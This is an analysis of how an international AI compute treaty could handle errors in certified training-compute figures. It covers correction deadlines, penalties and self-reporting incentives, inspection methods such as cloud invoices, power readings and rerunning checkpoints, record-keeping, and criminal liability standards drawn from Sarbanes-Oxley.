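Developers should report every error, including those they consider immaterial. Accounting allows a company to leave an immaterial error uncorrected because revising and auditing a full set of accounts may be expensive. Changing one number in a register costs much less. For each error, the developer could report the size, the cause, the date of discovery and whether it considers the error material. An auditor would confirm or reject that judgment, and nobody whose pay depends on the decision should take part in it.

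The penalties could also be designed so that less depends on whether an error is labelled material. An officer who would lose her whole bonus for a material error and nothing for an immaterial one would fight over every borderline case. She would have less reason to argue if she lost only the part of the bonus that the false figure had earned her. Inspectors should also re-examine a random sample of the errors that developers call immaterial, including some that look harmless, so that developers know any of these judgements might be checked.

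## How long a correction window should last and what it should protect

If a treaty requires developers to report every error, it must also set a deadline and decide what happens to an officer who meets it. A correction window is the period in which a developer can correct a misstatement with a reduced penalty or none. Most existing deadlines were designed for reports about a period that has already ended. Some are so long that a training run could end before the developer has to correct an error found during it.

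### Deadlines in other fields

The table compares seven rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires governments to declare certain chemicals and plants every year but has no general deadline for correcting a mistake, so its row uses the American regulations that apply the treaty to companies. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) Audit Policy, last revised in 2000, reduces penalties for companies that find and disclose their own violations. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have applied to AI developers.

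| Rule | What starts the clock | Length | What meeting the deadline earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC announcement that old accounts are unreliable | The company's conclusion, or its auditor's warning | Four business days | Compliance only |
| US greenhouse-gas reports | Discovery, or EPA's written notice | 45 days, with extensions | Compliance only |
| US amended tax returns | No clock, but the return must arrive before the tax authority makes contact about an examination | Open-ended | No accuracy penalty on the corrected amount, except for fraud |
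| US chemical weapons declarations | A change in key information, or the government's letter after an inspection | 15 days, or 45 after the letter | Compliance only |
| EU AI Act notice | The model meets the threshold, or the developer learns that it will | Two weeks | Compliance only |
| Commerce Department proposal | Notice that a filing is incomplete | 14 days, repeated if necessary | Compliance only |
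| EPA Audit Policy | Discovery of a violation | 21 days to disclose, normally 60 to correct | 75% or 100% off the punitive part of the penalty |

Only the tax rule and the Audit Policy reward a correction. The others require a filing by a certain date. The European notice would be the Commission's first sign that an earlier estimate below the threshold was wrong, though it isn't really a correction.

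The greenhouse-gas rule is the closest match for compute because it covers errors in an estimated physical quantity. The regulation, published on eCFR as *What are the general monitoring, reporting, recordkeeping and verification requirements*, requires a facility to correct any "substantive error", meaning one that affects the reported quantity or prevents anyone from verifying the data. If EPA raises the error first, the facility can either correct it or show that the original figure was right. The 45-day correction window includes time spent analysing the problem and corresponding with EPA, according to the programme's help page *What must I do if EPA notifies me*. A facility that asks in time gets another 30 days automatically, and EPA can extend the total to 180 days from the first notice.

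The programme still exists, but its future is uncertain. In September 2025 EPA proposed to end reporting for 46 source categories, according to EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026). The agency has not finalised the proposal, but it has twice postponed the deadline for 2025 reports, most recently to 10 March 2027. Two environmental groups have challenged the second postponement in court, according to National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements* (2026). A facility may therefore report emissions from January 2025 more than two years after they occurred.

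### The Commerce Department's proposal

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that AI developers notify it every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations, including runs planned for the next six months. The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) gave developers 30 days to answer the bureau's questions and seven days to clarify their answers. A paragraph headed "Corrections" required a developer to resubmit an incomplete filing within 14 days of the bureau's notice, and to repeat this until the filing was complete.

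That paragraph covered only missing information, so a developer that discovered an error in a complete filing had no deadline for reporting it and no promise of leniency. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that the bureau could have asked about topics beyond those listed in the rule, so it might have dealt with such errors in its questions.

The quarterly schedule was also slow compared with a training run. The filing dates included 15 April and 15 July, so a 90-day run that began on 16 April would have ended on 14 July, the day before the next filing. If an engineer had found an error on day 40 (25 May), the next scheduled report would have come too late to affect the run. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) asked for even less frequent reporting, once a year.

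The proposal seems to be dead. It relied partly on Executive Order 14110, which has been revoked. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that many rules made under the order remained in place until agencies rescinded them. A later order, reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind such actions if they conflicted with the new policy. But as far as the public record shows, this rule was never in place. The AGORA policy database's entry, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), lists it as proposed but not finalised.

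### An error on day 40 of a 90-day run

Suppose a developer certifies a forecast of 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP for a 90-day run under a limit of 10^25. Its software reports 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP a day, as planned. On day 40 an engineer finds that the software's formula leaves out some operations and that the true rate is 1.25 × 10^23. The run has used 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP so far, rather than the reported 4.0 × 10^24.

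The table shows what happens if training continues at the same rate and each deadline runs from day 40.

| Day | Event | True total (10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | The engineer finds the error | 5.0 |
| 46 | Four business days have passed, allowing for a weekend | 5.8 |
| 54 | Two weeks have passed | 6.8 |
| 61 | The Audit Policy's 21 days have passed | 7.6 |
| 73 | Last full day below a guard band at 9.2 × 10^24 | 9.1 |
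| 80 | The run reaches the limit | 10.0 |
| 85 | The greenhouse-gas programme's 45 days have passed | 10.6 |
| 90 | The run ends | 11.3 |
| 115 | The automatic 30-day extension has passed | 11.3 |

A developer that took the full 45 days would report the error five days after crossing the limit and still be on time. With the automatic extension, it could finish the model and report the error 25 days later. This delay does much more harm than the same delay in an emissions report, because on day 40 of a training run the developer can still prevent the breach. An emissions report covers a year that is already over, so a correction changes only the record.

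The deadline should therefore depend on how much room is left. If G is the guard band, C the corrected total so far and r the corrected daily rate, the number of days before the run reaches the guard band is

(G − C) / r.

On day 40 this is (9.2 − 5.0)/0.125, or about 33 days. If the engineer had found the error on day 70, fewer than four days would have been left. The developer may not know the exact size of the error at first, so it should use the highest plausible rate. If the true rate could be as high as 1.4 × 10^23 per day, the run may already have used 5.6 × 10^24 and could reach the guard band in about 25 days.

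A two-stage deadline would work better than a single one. The developer could have two business days to tell inspectors that the figure is wrong, whether it is too high or too low, and how high the total might be. It would then have 14 days to file a corrected figure, or less if the run could reach the guard band sooner. The developer would have little excuse for delaying the first notice, since it doesn't require a finished analysis.

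### Whether training must stop meanwhile

Stopping the run as soon as anyone finds an error would be the safest rule, but it would make engineers reluctant to look for errors. A run that does 1.25 × 10^23 FLOP a day at 40% utilisation uses about 3,700 H100 chips. Pausing it for two weeks would cost about $2.5 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, even though the run is halfway to the limit.

A better rule would let training continue to a stopping point based on the highest plausible rate, and no further until inspectors accept a corrected figure. In the example, the developer could train for another 25 days while it investigated. If it found the error after the run had passed the guard band, it would have to stop at once and save a checkpoint. The checkpoint would let it resume without losing work if the error turned out smaller than it feared.

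Early notice also helps the developer. Training schedules usually reduce the size of the model's updates towards the end of a run, and a run that stops unexpectedly misses that stage. If the developer learns on day 40 that the run has to finish by day 73, it can change the schedule and probably get a better model than if inspectors stop the run on day 73 without warning.

### When the clock should start

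The correction window could start when the developer makes the error, when it discovers the error, or when it should have discovered it. The first is the easiest to date but the least useful. If the wrong formula was in place on day 1, a 14-day window would have closed almost four weeks before the engineer noticed the error.

Starting the correction window when the developer should have found the error punishes carelessness, but it can also discourage reporting. Suppose a weekly comparison with the chips' counters would have revealed the error on day 7. A 14-day window would have closed on day 21, so by day 40 the officer would have no protection and less reason to report. It would be better to start the window when the developer actually finds the error and make the missed weekly check a separate violation with a smaller penalty.

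"Discovery" still needs a definition. The SEC's four days begin only when a company concludes that nobody should rely on its accounts, which can be long after someone first suspects a problem. Under EPA's Audit Policy, the 21 days begin when any officer, employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation has occurred or may have occurred. A compute treaty should follow EPA here, because otherwise an engineer's warning could sit in a manager's inbox until the run was over. The certifying officer shouldn't face prosecution for a delay she didn't know about, but the company should be held responsible for it.

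### Inspectors and whistleblowers

If a developer can correct its figure without penalty after an inspector has found the error, it has little reason to correct it earlier. American tax law avoids this by ending the protection for amended returns, at the latest, when the Internal Revenue Service first contacts the taxpayer about an examination. The Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy similarly excludes violations that the government or a third party was already likely to identify.

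A routine compute inspection shouldn't end a developer's protection for every model it has ever trained. The notice could name the models and periods under examination, and the developer would lose protection only for those. Inspectors would also need to be able to arrive unannounced. Otherwise, a developer could leave a low figure in place and correct it the day before the visit.

Whistleblowers are harder to deal with, because a company may not know that one has come forward. Under the IRS's separate practice for taxpayers who fear prosecution, a disclosure is too late if an informant has already told the IRS. The US Justice Department adopted a more generous rule for corporate crime in 2024. A company can still qualify for leniency if it discloses the matter within 120 days of receiving an internal report, even if the whistleblower reached the department first. That period is a month longer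 than the whole training run in the example, but an officer who reports within her two days likewise shouldn't lose protection because an employee told the inspectors first.

Outside reports are still valuable. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, suggested in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* adding a voluntary way for company staff and third parties to report under the Commerce Department's rule. This would also make a company less confident that an error it chose to ignore would stay secret.

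### Penalties and prosecution

An amended tax return removes only a civil penalty, and it doesn't do so if the original return was fraudulent. EPA's Audit Policy goes further, because the agency generally does not recommend criminal prosecution of a company that meets the policy's conditions, but individual managers and employees have no such assurance.

Copying this for compute certificates would be a mistake. The officer is the person who could go to prison, and she may also be the one who decides whether to report. If a correction protected the company but served as evidence against her, she would have a strong reason to delay. The protection should cover her personally, and she should be able to file a correction without her employer's approval.

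If the person who certified a figure made an honest or careless error, a timely correction should rule out criminal charges. It should not automatically do so for a deliberate lie, but a liar who gets no credit for confessing has nothing to gain by it. American perjury law has a compromise for court proceedings. A witness who admits a lie in the same proceeding can sometimes escape prosecution, though most federal appeals courts require both that the lie has not yet substantially affected the case and that it was not already about to come out. A treaty could likewise be more lenient while training is still under way, because a confession on day 40 can prevent a breach, whereas one on day 100 can only help inspectors deal with it.

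Like a tolerance, this protection would apply only to the false figure, not to a model above the limit.

The Audit Policy excludes violations that a company finds through monitoring or audits the law already requires. This condition would defeat the purpose of a compute treaty, because requiring weekly checks and then denying protection for whatever they revealed would discourage companies from doing the checks properly.

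### How large the reduction has to be

To see why protection matters, suppose a certificate has a 10% chance of containing an honest error, inspectors catch 20% of errors, and the penalty is $10 million. Suppose also that an internal audit costs $50,000 and finds any error.

A company that doesn't look for errors has an expected penalty of 10% × 20% × $10 million, or $200,000. If it audits the figure and reports any error it finds, but gets no reduction in the penalty, its expected cost is $1.05 million. Auditing saves the company money only if voluntary correction reduces the penalty by more than 85%, so the Audit Policy's lower discount of 75% would not be enough.

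A company that already knows about the error needs slightly less encouragement to report it. If it stays silent, it can expect to pay 20% of $10 million, or $2 million, so it gains by reporting if the reduction exceeds 80%. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) makes the general argument that a regulator can encourage self-reporting without weakening deterrence by charging people who report themselves about as much as they would expect to pay if they stayed silent.

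If the correction window is too short to investigate a discrepancy, an engineer who starts looking may put the company in breach of the deadline, and some companies will prefer not to look. But if a long window stays open after inspectors make contact, a dishonest company can certify a low figure and correct it only if someone notices. Its expected penalty is then zero, compared with $2 million if protection ends at first contact. Reducing protection for repeated understatements would also help. The Audit Policy generally excludes a company that has had the same or a closely related violation at the same facility within three years.

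### What tax and environmental programmes have achieved

The largest American example concerns hidden foreign bank accounts. From 2009 the IRS ran a series of programmes in which taxpayers who came forward paid back taxes and a reduced penalty and generally avoided prosecution. When the IRS announced in 2018 that it would close the last programme, it said that more than 56,000 taxpayers had taken part and had paid $11.1 billion, or about $200,000 each. Participation peaked at about 18,000 in 2011 and fell to 600 in 2017.

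The first programme opened soon after the Swiss bank UBS agreed to give the American authorities the names of some of its clients, so the offer of leniency coincided with a much greater risk of getting caught. Johannesen and colleagues (2020), in *Taxing Hidden Wealth*, used tax records to estimate that the whole enforcement campaign led about 50,000 people to disclose accounts worth roughly $100 billion. Most of them simply began reporting their accounts outside the official programmes, without admitting that they had broken the rules before.

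An AI developer could do the same by quietly using the right formula in its next certificate. A treaty could prevent this by requiring developers to start each new total from the previous one and explain any difference.

The evidence on EPA's Audit Policy is also mixed. According to the agency, about 670 organisations had used it by September 1999 to disclose actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. But Pfaff and Sanchirico (*Big Field, Small Potatoes*, 2004) compared these cases with violations EPA had found itself and concluded that the typical self-reported violation was relatively minor. Companies reported paperwork problems more often than excess pollution.

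*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action, and more likely if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. A later study by Short and Toffel found that facilities that disclosed violations later improved their compliance. These facilities chose to take part, so they may already have been more conscientious than others. Still, the tax and environmental results both suggest that a compute treaty can't rely on leniency alone, because companies are more likely to correct a serious error if they think inspectors might find it first.

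## How outsiders could check a certified figure

Suppose a treaty allows a 10% error in a final compute figure. If the developer's figure has a standard error of 5% and an inspector's own estimate has one of 10%, the gap between them has a standard error of √(5² + 10²), or about 11%. Only a gap of more than about twice that, or 22%, would be clear evidence of something other than chance. Inspectors would usually miss an understatement of 15%, even though it exceeds the treaty's limit, and they could not reliably detect a missing data centre that contributed 3% of the total.

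Inspectors could instead find that data centre through its operator's invoices and the staff who know which jobs ran there. A treaty can set a tolerance finer than its inspectors can measure, but they must then enforce it through documents and witnesses. Measurement still helps, because it limits how far the documented figure can differ from the true one.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) points out that large AI projects usually involve hundreds of employees. The engineers on a run, the managers who ordered it and the staff who look after the chips might all know that a declaration was false. Inspectors could ask an engineer to check the part of the declaration that covers her own work. To protect anyone with something to report, the company would send all relevant staff to the inspectors on routine visits of equal length. This could still fail if the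 company told only a few loyal people the truth. Witnesses are also less useful for catching small errors, since an engineer will remember a second data centre but probably not whether utilisation was 36% or 38%.

### Comparing the developer's own estimates

The least intrusive check uses only what the developer submits. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators ask for both a hardware-based and an architecture-based estimate. They would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. They warn that smaller gaps are hard to attribute to fraud, since the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two anyway.

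A tenfold tolerance between the two estimates is much too coarse for a ban. An officer could certify 9 × 10^24 FLOP from her chip records for a model whose design and data imply 8 × 10^25, and still be within it. The figures for Llama 3.1 suggest that a developer with full logs should be able to bring its two estimates within about 20% of each other. A treaty could require a written explanation of any larger gap without treating the gap as an offence. Inspectors should also ask for utilisation from the chips' counters, so that the two estimates are independent.

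This check can't detect a careful fraud, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge, because the developer supplies all the numbers. But every extra document that has to agree with the others makes a false figure harder to maintain. The AI Act already requires developers to document training time and energy consumption as well as compute.

Regulators can also estimate training compute from a finished language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts unseen text and falls fairly smoothly as compute grows. The estimate is very rough. If loss falls with the 0.05 power of compute, an illustrative rate, 22% more compute reduces loss by only 1%, and better training data could easily do the same. Erben and colleagues suggest this method for spot checks of models reported as clearly below the threshold, where it might reveal an error of several times the reported figure.

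### Records that cloud providers hold

Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers, which have records of how many chips they used and for how long. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) explain in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers already hold billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. With this data, a provider can probably distinguish a large training run from other work and estimate how much compute it took, without seeing the customer's code.

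Suppose the officer's company rented H100s. At 36% utilisation, 9 × 10^24 FLOP would take about 7.0 million chip-hours. If the invoices show 8.6 million, the extra hours could have raised the total to 1.1 × 10^25, and the company has to show what else it used them for. Even if the invoices match her 7.0 million, the total still depends on utilisation. The same hours would give 10^25 FLOP at 40% and 1.5 × 10^25 at 60%. Erben and colleagues therefore treat cloud records as an upper bound on the size of a run.

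The records also can't settle most disputes over counting. Heim and colleagues say providers can't currently verify details such as the type of training data without access to the customer's code and data. An invoice therefore won't show which hours were used for synthetic data and which for failed runs.

A developer may also use several providers, or belong to the same company as its provider. European regulators face a legal problem too, because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their providers for records to prove compliance. An officer certifying a figure near a limit would have good reason to request these records, since the invoices come from someone else.

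### What electricity use can show

If a developer owns its data centre, inspectors can partly rely on the electricity meter instead of an invoice. They can divide the energy a run used by the actual power draw of each server to get the number of server-hours. In tests on a server with eight H100s, the highest draw during training was about 8.4 kW, while the manufacturer's rating was 10.2 kW. Using the rating would undercount chip-hours by about 18%.

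Estimating operations directly from energy is harder. According to Baker and colleagues, the energy a chip needs for each operation depends on the number format, the amount of data it moves, its clock speed and its cooling.

*Estimating LLM Training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes an early attempt to estimate training compute on one small computer board. In 2026 the same researcher repeated the experiment on two V100s, an older NVIDIA data-centre chip. The researcher ran 88 configurations of a small language model, varying features such as width, depth and text length, and recorded the chips' power use. Separate software calculated the true number of operations from the matrix sizes.

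The researcher fitted the estimator to a random two-thirds of the configurations and tested it on the remaining third, then repeated this with 200 different splits. A simple formula using only power had a median error of 12.9%. Adding data on memory use and traffic between the chips raised the error to 15.1%. A small neural network did best, with a median error of 10.4%.

If the errors follow a bell curve, a median error of 10.4% corresponds to a standard error of about 15%. An inspector would then need an estimate of at least 1.33 × 10^25 to be 95% confident that a model had exceeded a limit of 10^25.

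The experiment used two chips, random text, and only configurations that kept both chips busy at least 80% of the time. It is unclear whether the method would work on thousands of newer chips, where network delays and hardware failures also affect power use. The readings came from sensors on the chips themselves, so an inspector would need an independent meter. A longer run might not reduce the error, because an error that comes from the model's shape would persist. The error also rose when the researcher designed workloads to mislead the estimator.

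Power readings may be better at showing whether a data centre is training a model at all. Each training step alternates heavy calculation with communication between chips, so power use rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated meter readings for a whole data centre. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Over the 288 five-minute periods in a day, that rate would produce about three false alarms, so inspectors would have to judge from longer records.

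The method could reveal a training run at a site that the developer said was only answering customers' questions, but it doesn't count operations. It has not yet been tested on readings from a real data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm can trigger a false detection.

### Accounting for every operation

Inspectors can also start from all the computing a data centre could have done and ask the developer to account for it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a register of what the chips did that inspectors verify. The developer then has to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. The chip-hour balance modelled on plutonium accounts is a simple version of this method.

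A complete register can still be false. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer that claims to use 80% of its data centre for running models and 20% for training, but is using all of it to train one model. If the chips are equally efficient throughout, the true training compute is five times the declared amount, even though the hours add up.

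Baker and colleagues therefore propose checking how many chip-hours the declared work should have needed:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Inspectors would deliberately assume a high utilisation, so that a developer couldn't hide extra work by claiming that its chips ran slowly. This can be unfair to an honest developer whose chips ran less efficiently than assumed. Suppose a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP took 6.3 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. An inspector who assumes 50% will conclude that it needed only 5.1 million H100-hours. At that utilisation, the other 1.2 million or so could have supplied another 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP, which would bring the total above a limit of 10^25.

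Baker and colleagues suggest assuming a utilisation that developers can achieve in practice and helping less efficient developers to reach it. Readings from the chips' counters would also help. Inspectors must check the developer's other work as carefully as the certified run, because a developer that overstates the chip-hours spent on that work could hide undeclared training in the excess.

Future hardware might make much of this unnecessary. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes secure processors that attach a "receipt" to each intermediate result, recording the number of operations used to produce it. Inspectors could trace the receipts back to the start of training and add them up, as long as the system didn't count the same work twice. This is still only a proposal. Baker and colleagues expect checks from outside the chips to remain imprecise, and recommend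 them mainly where a small undeclared share of compute is tolerable.

### The gap left by recomputation

Even an honest developer's declared figure may not match its chips' total if it reports only the operations its model required. Suppose a developer declares 10^25 operations for a run in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The difference can come from recomputation, and the European convention doesn't count repeated operations, so 10^25 may be correct. But an inspector who knows only the two totals can't explain the remaining 5 × 10^24 operations, which equal half the declared figure.

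Repeating the whole forward pass once adds only a third to the operation count, which would raise 10^25 operations to about 1.33 × 10^25. If the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, the developer still has to explain the remaining 1.7 × 10^24.

A reporting form should ask which parts of the model the developer recomputed, how many times, at what text lengths and on which dates, not just whether the developer used recomputation. *NSP* (2026), a paper on training with texts of different lengths, notes that developers can recompute anything from whole layers to individual parts of them. With long texts, recomputing attention takes much more computation than recomputing most other parts.

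It should also require two totals, one for the operations the model required and one for the operations the chips performed, with every difference between them listed. An invented example could look like this:

| Line on the form | Amount (10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Operations the model required | 10.0 |
| Repeated forward passes | 3.3 |
| Steps repeated after hardware failures | 0.5 |
| Arithmetic on padding | 0.2 |
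| Unexplained | 1.0 |
| **Operations the chips performed** | **15.0** |

The inspector now has to investigate 10^24 operations instead of 5 × 10^24. The form should also state which total each utilisation figure refers to. In this example, a run with a model FLOP utilisation of 30% would have a hardware utilisation of 45%, and using the second figure in place of the first would raise the estimate by half.

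### Re-running samples of training

Inspectors with access to the model, data and code can repeat part of the training. Developers save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, during a run. An inspector picks two consecutive checkpoints at random, repeats the training from the first and checks whether the result matches the second.

A repeated calculation won't match the original exactly, because different chips round numbers differently. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reports that these differences were small enough for checks on training, but grew when the repeated calculation was longer. For checks on a model's answers, the common 16-bit format bfloat16 produced errors too large for a reliable test.

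Repeating a few training steps is probably the best protection against a wrong formula. The inspector can count the operations in each step with the chips' counters, subtract the recomputed operations and multiply by the number of steps in the run. This would quickly have exposed the error in the NVIDIA job whose software reported 2.9 times the corrected utilisation.

Suppose a developer divides its run into 1,000 segments and 10% of them are false. An inspector who checks 22 at random has a 90% chance of finding at least one false segment. If only 2% are false, the inspector has to check about 114 to have the same chance. For a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, repeating 22 full segments would take about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, so inspectors might choose shorter segments.

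Checking a model's answers takes much less compute. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) estimates that repeating 3,200 answers from a model with 100 billion active parameters would take about 3.8 × 10^18 operations. That is about a hundred-thousandth of the daily compute of a service the size of OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to many models. Inspectors could use this method to check synthetic data or a developer's claim that its chips were serving customers.

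The main obstacle is secrecy, since the inspector needs the company's most valuable files. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the work in a data centre that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart suggest the same but call it "a tall order". Rerunning sampled segments also can't find a segment that the developer never declared, so inspectors would still need to account for all the chip-hours.

### When many reports err in the same direction

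Repeated errors in the same direction can suggest bias even when each one is within tolerance. Suppose a developer's reports each have a standard error of 15%, and nine of them are 15% too low on average. Each may be within a 30% tolerance. But if the errors are independent, the average of nine has a standard error of only 15%/√9, or 5%, so the observed average is three standard errors below zero. An unbiased developer would produce an average that low about once in 740 times.

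If all nine reports are too low, outsiders can use an even simpler test that doesn't depend on the standard error. If an honest report is as likely to be too high as too low, the chance that all nine are too low is 1 in 512.

Inspectors need something better to compare the reports with, such as figures from repeated training steps. The 15% must also include the error in those figures. If the inspectors' method gives figures that are 10% too high, that error accounts for most of the apparent bias.

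The assumption that errors are independent matters even more. A developer that uses the same formula for nine models will repeat any error in that formula in all nine figures. If half of the variance in its errors comes from a shared source, the standard error of the average is 11%, not 5%, and an average shortfall of 15% is only 1.3 standard errors from zero. If all of the variance is shared, the average of nine reports is no more precise than a single report.

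Small biases are also hard to find. Inspectors would need 81 independent reports for a 5% bias to reach three standard errors, and few developers train that many large models. Testing many developers raises the risk of a false alarm. If inspectors test 50 honest developers, the chance that at least one will fail the three-standard-error test is about 6%.

A well-established bias justifies a closer look, but it doesn't prove intent, because a shared formula can also cause it. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for clarification and then investigate the doubtful site or activity more intensively. In extreme cases, inspectors could demand that the developer switch off its chips during the investigation. A developer that learns of a bias should correct its method for the next report, and failing to do so would be much harder to explain than the original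 error.

### Records that can show an error was honest

An officer who made an honest mistake may have to prove it years later, after the engineers have left and the company has replaced its chips. The supporting records that Erben and colleagues list are a start, but for a certificate that carries a criminal penalty, the company should keep more:

| Record | What it could show later |
|---|---|
| Chips and running times at every site, with invoices and meter readings | Which site the company missed, and what it did to find them all |
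| Raw utilisation readings | Whether the officer's choice of utilisation was reasonable |
| Model design, token counts and text lengths for each phase | What the correct formula would have given |
| The formula and software version in use on the day of signing | Whether the same mistake affected other models |
| Recomputation settings, with dates | Why the chips did more work than the model required |
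| Forecasts and later changes to the plan | Whether the run grew after the officer signed the forecast |
| Every estimate, including rejected ones, with reasons | Whether she chose the best figure or the most convenient one |
| Her questions to the engineers, and their answers | What she knew when she signed |
| Checkpoints, data order and random seeds | Whether inspectors can reproduce the training |
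| A log of errors, with dates of discovery | Whether the company reported them in time |

Records of the rejected estimates are especially important. If the engineers considered utilisations of 36%, 40% and 44%, a note written at the time explaining why they chose 36% could clear the officer. If the company kept only the 36% figure, inspectors might suspect that she chose it to stay under the limit.

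Inspectors also need to know that nobody rewrote the records after signing. On the day it signs, the company could give them a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. The hash wouldn't reveal any secrets, and inspectors could later use it to confirm that they were reading the original file, though not that the original was true.

The company should keep these records for as long as anyone could prosecute the officer. Logs are small, but checkpoints can be very large. For a model with 405 billion parameters, a checkpoint at 12 bytes per parameter is nearly 5 terabytes, so 1,000 of them would need almost 5,000 terabytes. A treaty could let the company delete most of them once inspectors have chosen a random sample to keep. The inspectors should choose the sample, because a company that decides what to delete will find it hard to prove that the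 missing files were harmless.

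## When a false figure becomes a crime

Good records can show what an officer knew when she signed a compute figure, but a treaty must define how much she had to know for a false figure to be a crime. American law on company accounts, fraud and perjury has several standards for this. Courts developed some of them in civil cases, and those are poorly suited to a certificate that carries criminal penalties.

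### From an honest mistake to a deliberate lie

The US Supreme Court compared several states of mind in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011), a civil case. A negligent person should have known of a substantial and unjustified risk but didn't. A reckless person knows of the risk and goes ahead anyway. A wilfully blind person believes something is very probably true and takes deliberate steps to avoid finding out. Actual knowledge comes next. "Wilfully" has several meanings, but in criminal law it usually means the person also knew their conduct was unlawful.

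In the table, an officer certifies 9 × 10^24 FLOP under a limit of 10^25, but her figure leaves out 2 × 10^24 FLOP from a rented data centre.

| State of mind | What happened before she signed |
|---|---|
| Reasonable error | Her staff checked every invoice, but the data centre's owner had billed the hours to the wrong customer |
| Negligence | Nobody compared the list of sites with the invoices, and she didn't think to ask |
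| Recklessness | An engineer told her that a site might be missing, and she signed without checking |
| Wilful blindness | She was almost sure that a site was missing and told the engineers not to send her its logs |
| Knowledge | She had seen the logs, but wrongly thought the law let her add the site in the next report |
| Wilfulness | She had seen the logs and knew that signing was a crime |

An officer is reckless rather than negligent if she was aware of the risk that the figure was wrong, so evidence that she opened a single email can decide a case. Some civil courts also call people reckless if the risk was so obvious that they should have known about it. A treaty should rule out that meaning, because it would allow a court to convict an officer of recklessness when she was only careless.

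An officer who certifies that a model is "below 10^25" may know of a substantial risk that the statement is false, even if her engineers did everything properly. A recklessness offence could then apply to her, so it is fair only if the certificate lets her state the uncertainty instead.

### What executives certify under Sarbanes-Oxley

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Two of its sections require the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its periodic reports.

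Section 302 requires each certifying officer to state that she has reviewed the report and that, to her knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and the accounts are fair in all material respects. She also takes responsibility for the company's internal controls, the procedures meant to catch errors. She certifies that she has evaluated them and told the auditors about any serious weakness and any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in the controls. Section 302 has no criminal penalty of its own, but the SEC can bring a civil case over a false certificate.

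Section 906 sets the prison terms. According to the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, the officers must certify that the report "fully complies" with the reporting requirements and "fairly presents, in all material respects," the company's finances. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't faces up to $1 million in fines and 10 years in prison. If the officer does so "willfully," the maximum rises to $5 million and 20 years.

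Both levels require knowledge, so neither negligence nor recklessness is enough. It isn't obvious what "willfully" adds, because an officer who knows that a report breaks the requirements will usually know that certifying it is wrong. A treaty that doubled the prison term for willfulness would need to define the difference.

The section's criminal penalties apply only to someone who certifies, so an officer who refuses to sign doesn't commit this offence, despite the title "Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports". A compute treaty should keep that protection for an officer who doubts the figure, but penalise a company that files no certificate.

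Section 302 would be the better model for most of a compute certificate, because it covers the system that produces the number. An officer could certify that she had reviewed the total, checked how the company logs its training runs, and told the auditor which data centres had incomplete logs. She would also have to report an engineer who had altered a utilisation log, even if the change moved the total by only 0.2%.

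### The Scrushy case

No official count of section 906 charges seems to exist, and the known cases are few. The best-known ended in an acquittal.

HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals, overstated its earnings by $2.7 billion. In March 2003 two of its former executives pleaded guilty to charges that included false certification. That October, prosecutors charged the company's founder and former chief executive, Richard Scrushy, with crimes including three counts of wilfully certifying false reports. He was the first chief executive charged under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

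His lawyers argued that section 906 made crimes of ordinary, unintentional acts by company officers, according to Euromoney's *HealthSouth challenges constitutionality of Sarbox*. That argument is hard to reconcile with the section's text, which requires knowledge. The federal court in Alabama ruled that both "willfully certifies" and "fairly presents, in all material respects" were clear enough to be constitutional, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *Compliance Hotline* (2004).

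The jury acquitted Scrushy on every count, even though fifteen former executives had pleaded guilty and five of them, all former chief financial officers, had testified against him, according to PBS's *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy Found Not Guilty on All 36 Charges*. Before the verdict, the jury was deadlocked for weeks and had to start again when a juror fell ill, as JURIST's *Scrushy acquitted on all charges in corporate fraud trial* (2005) reported.

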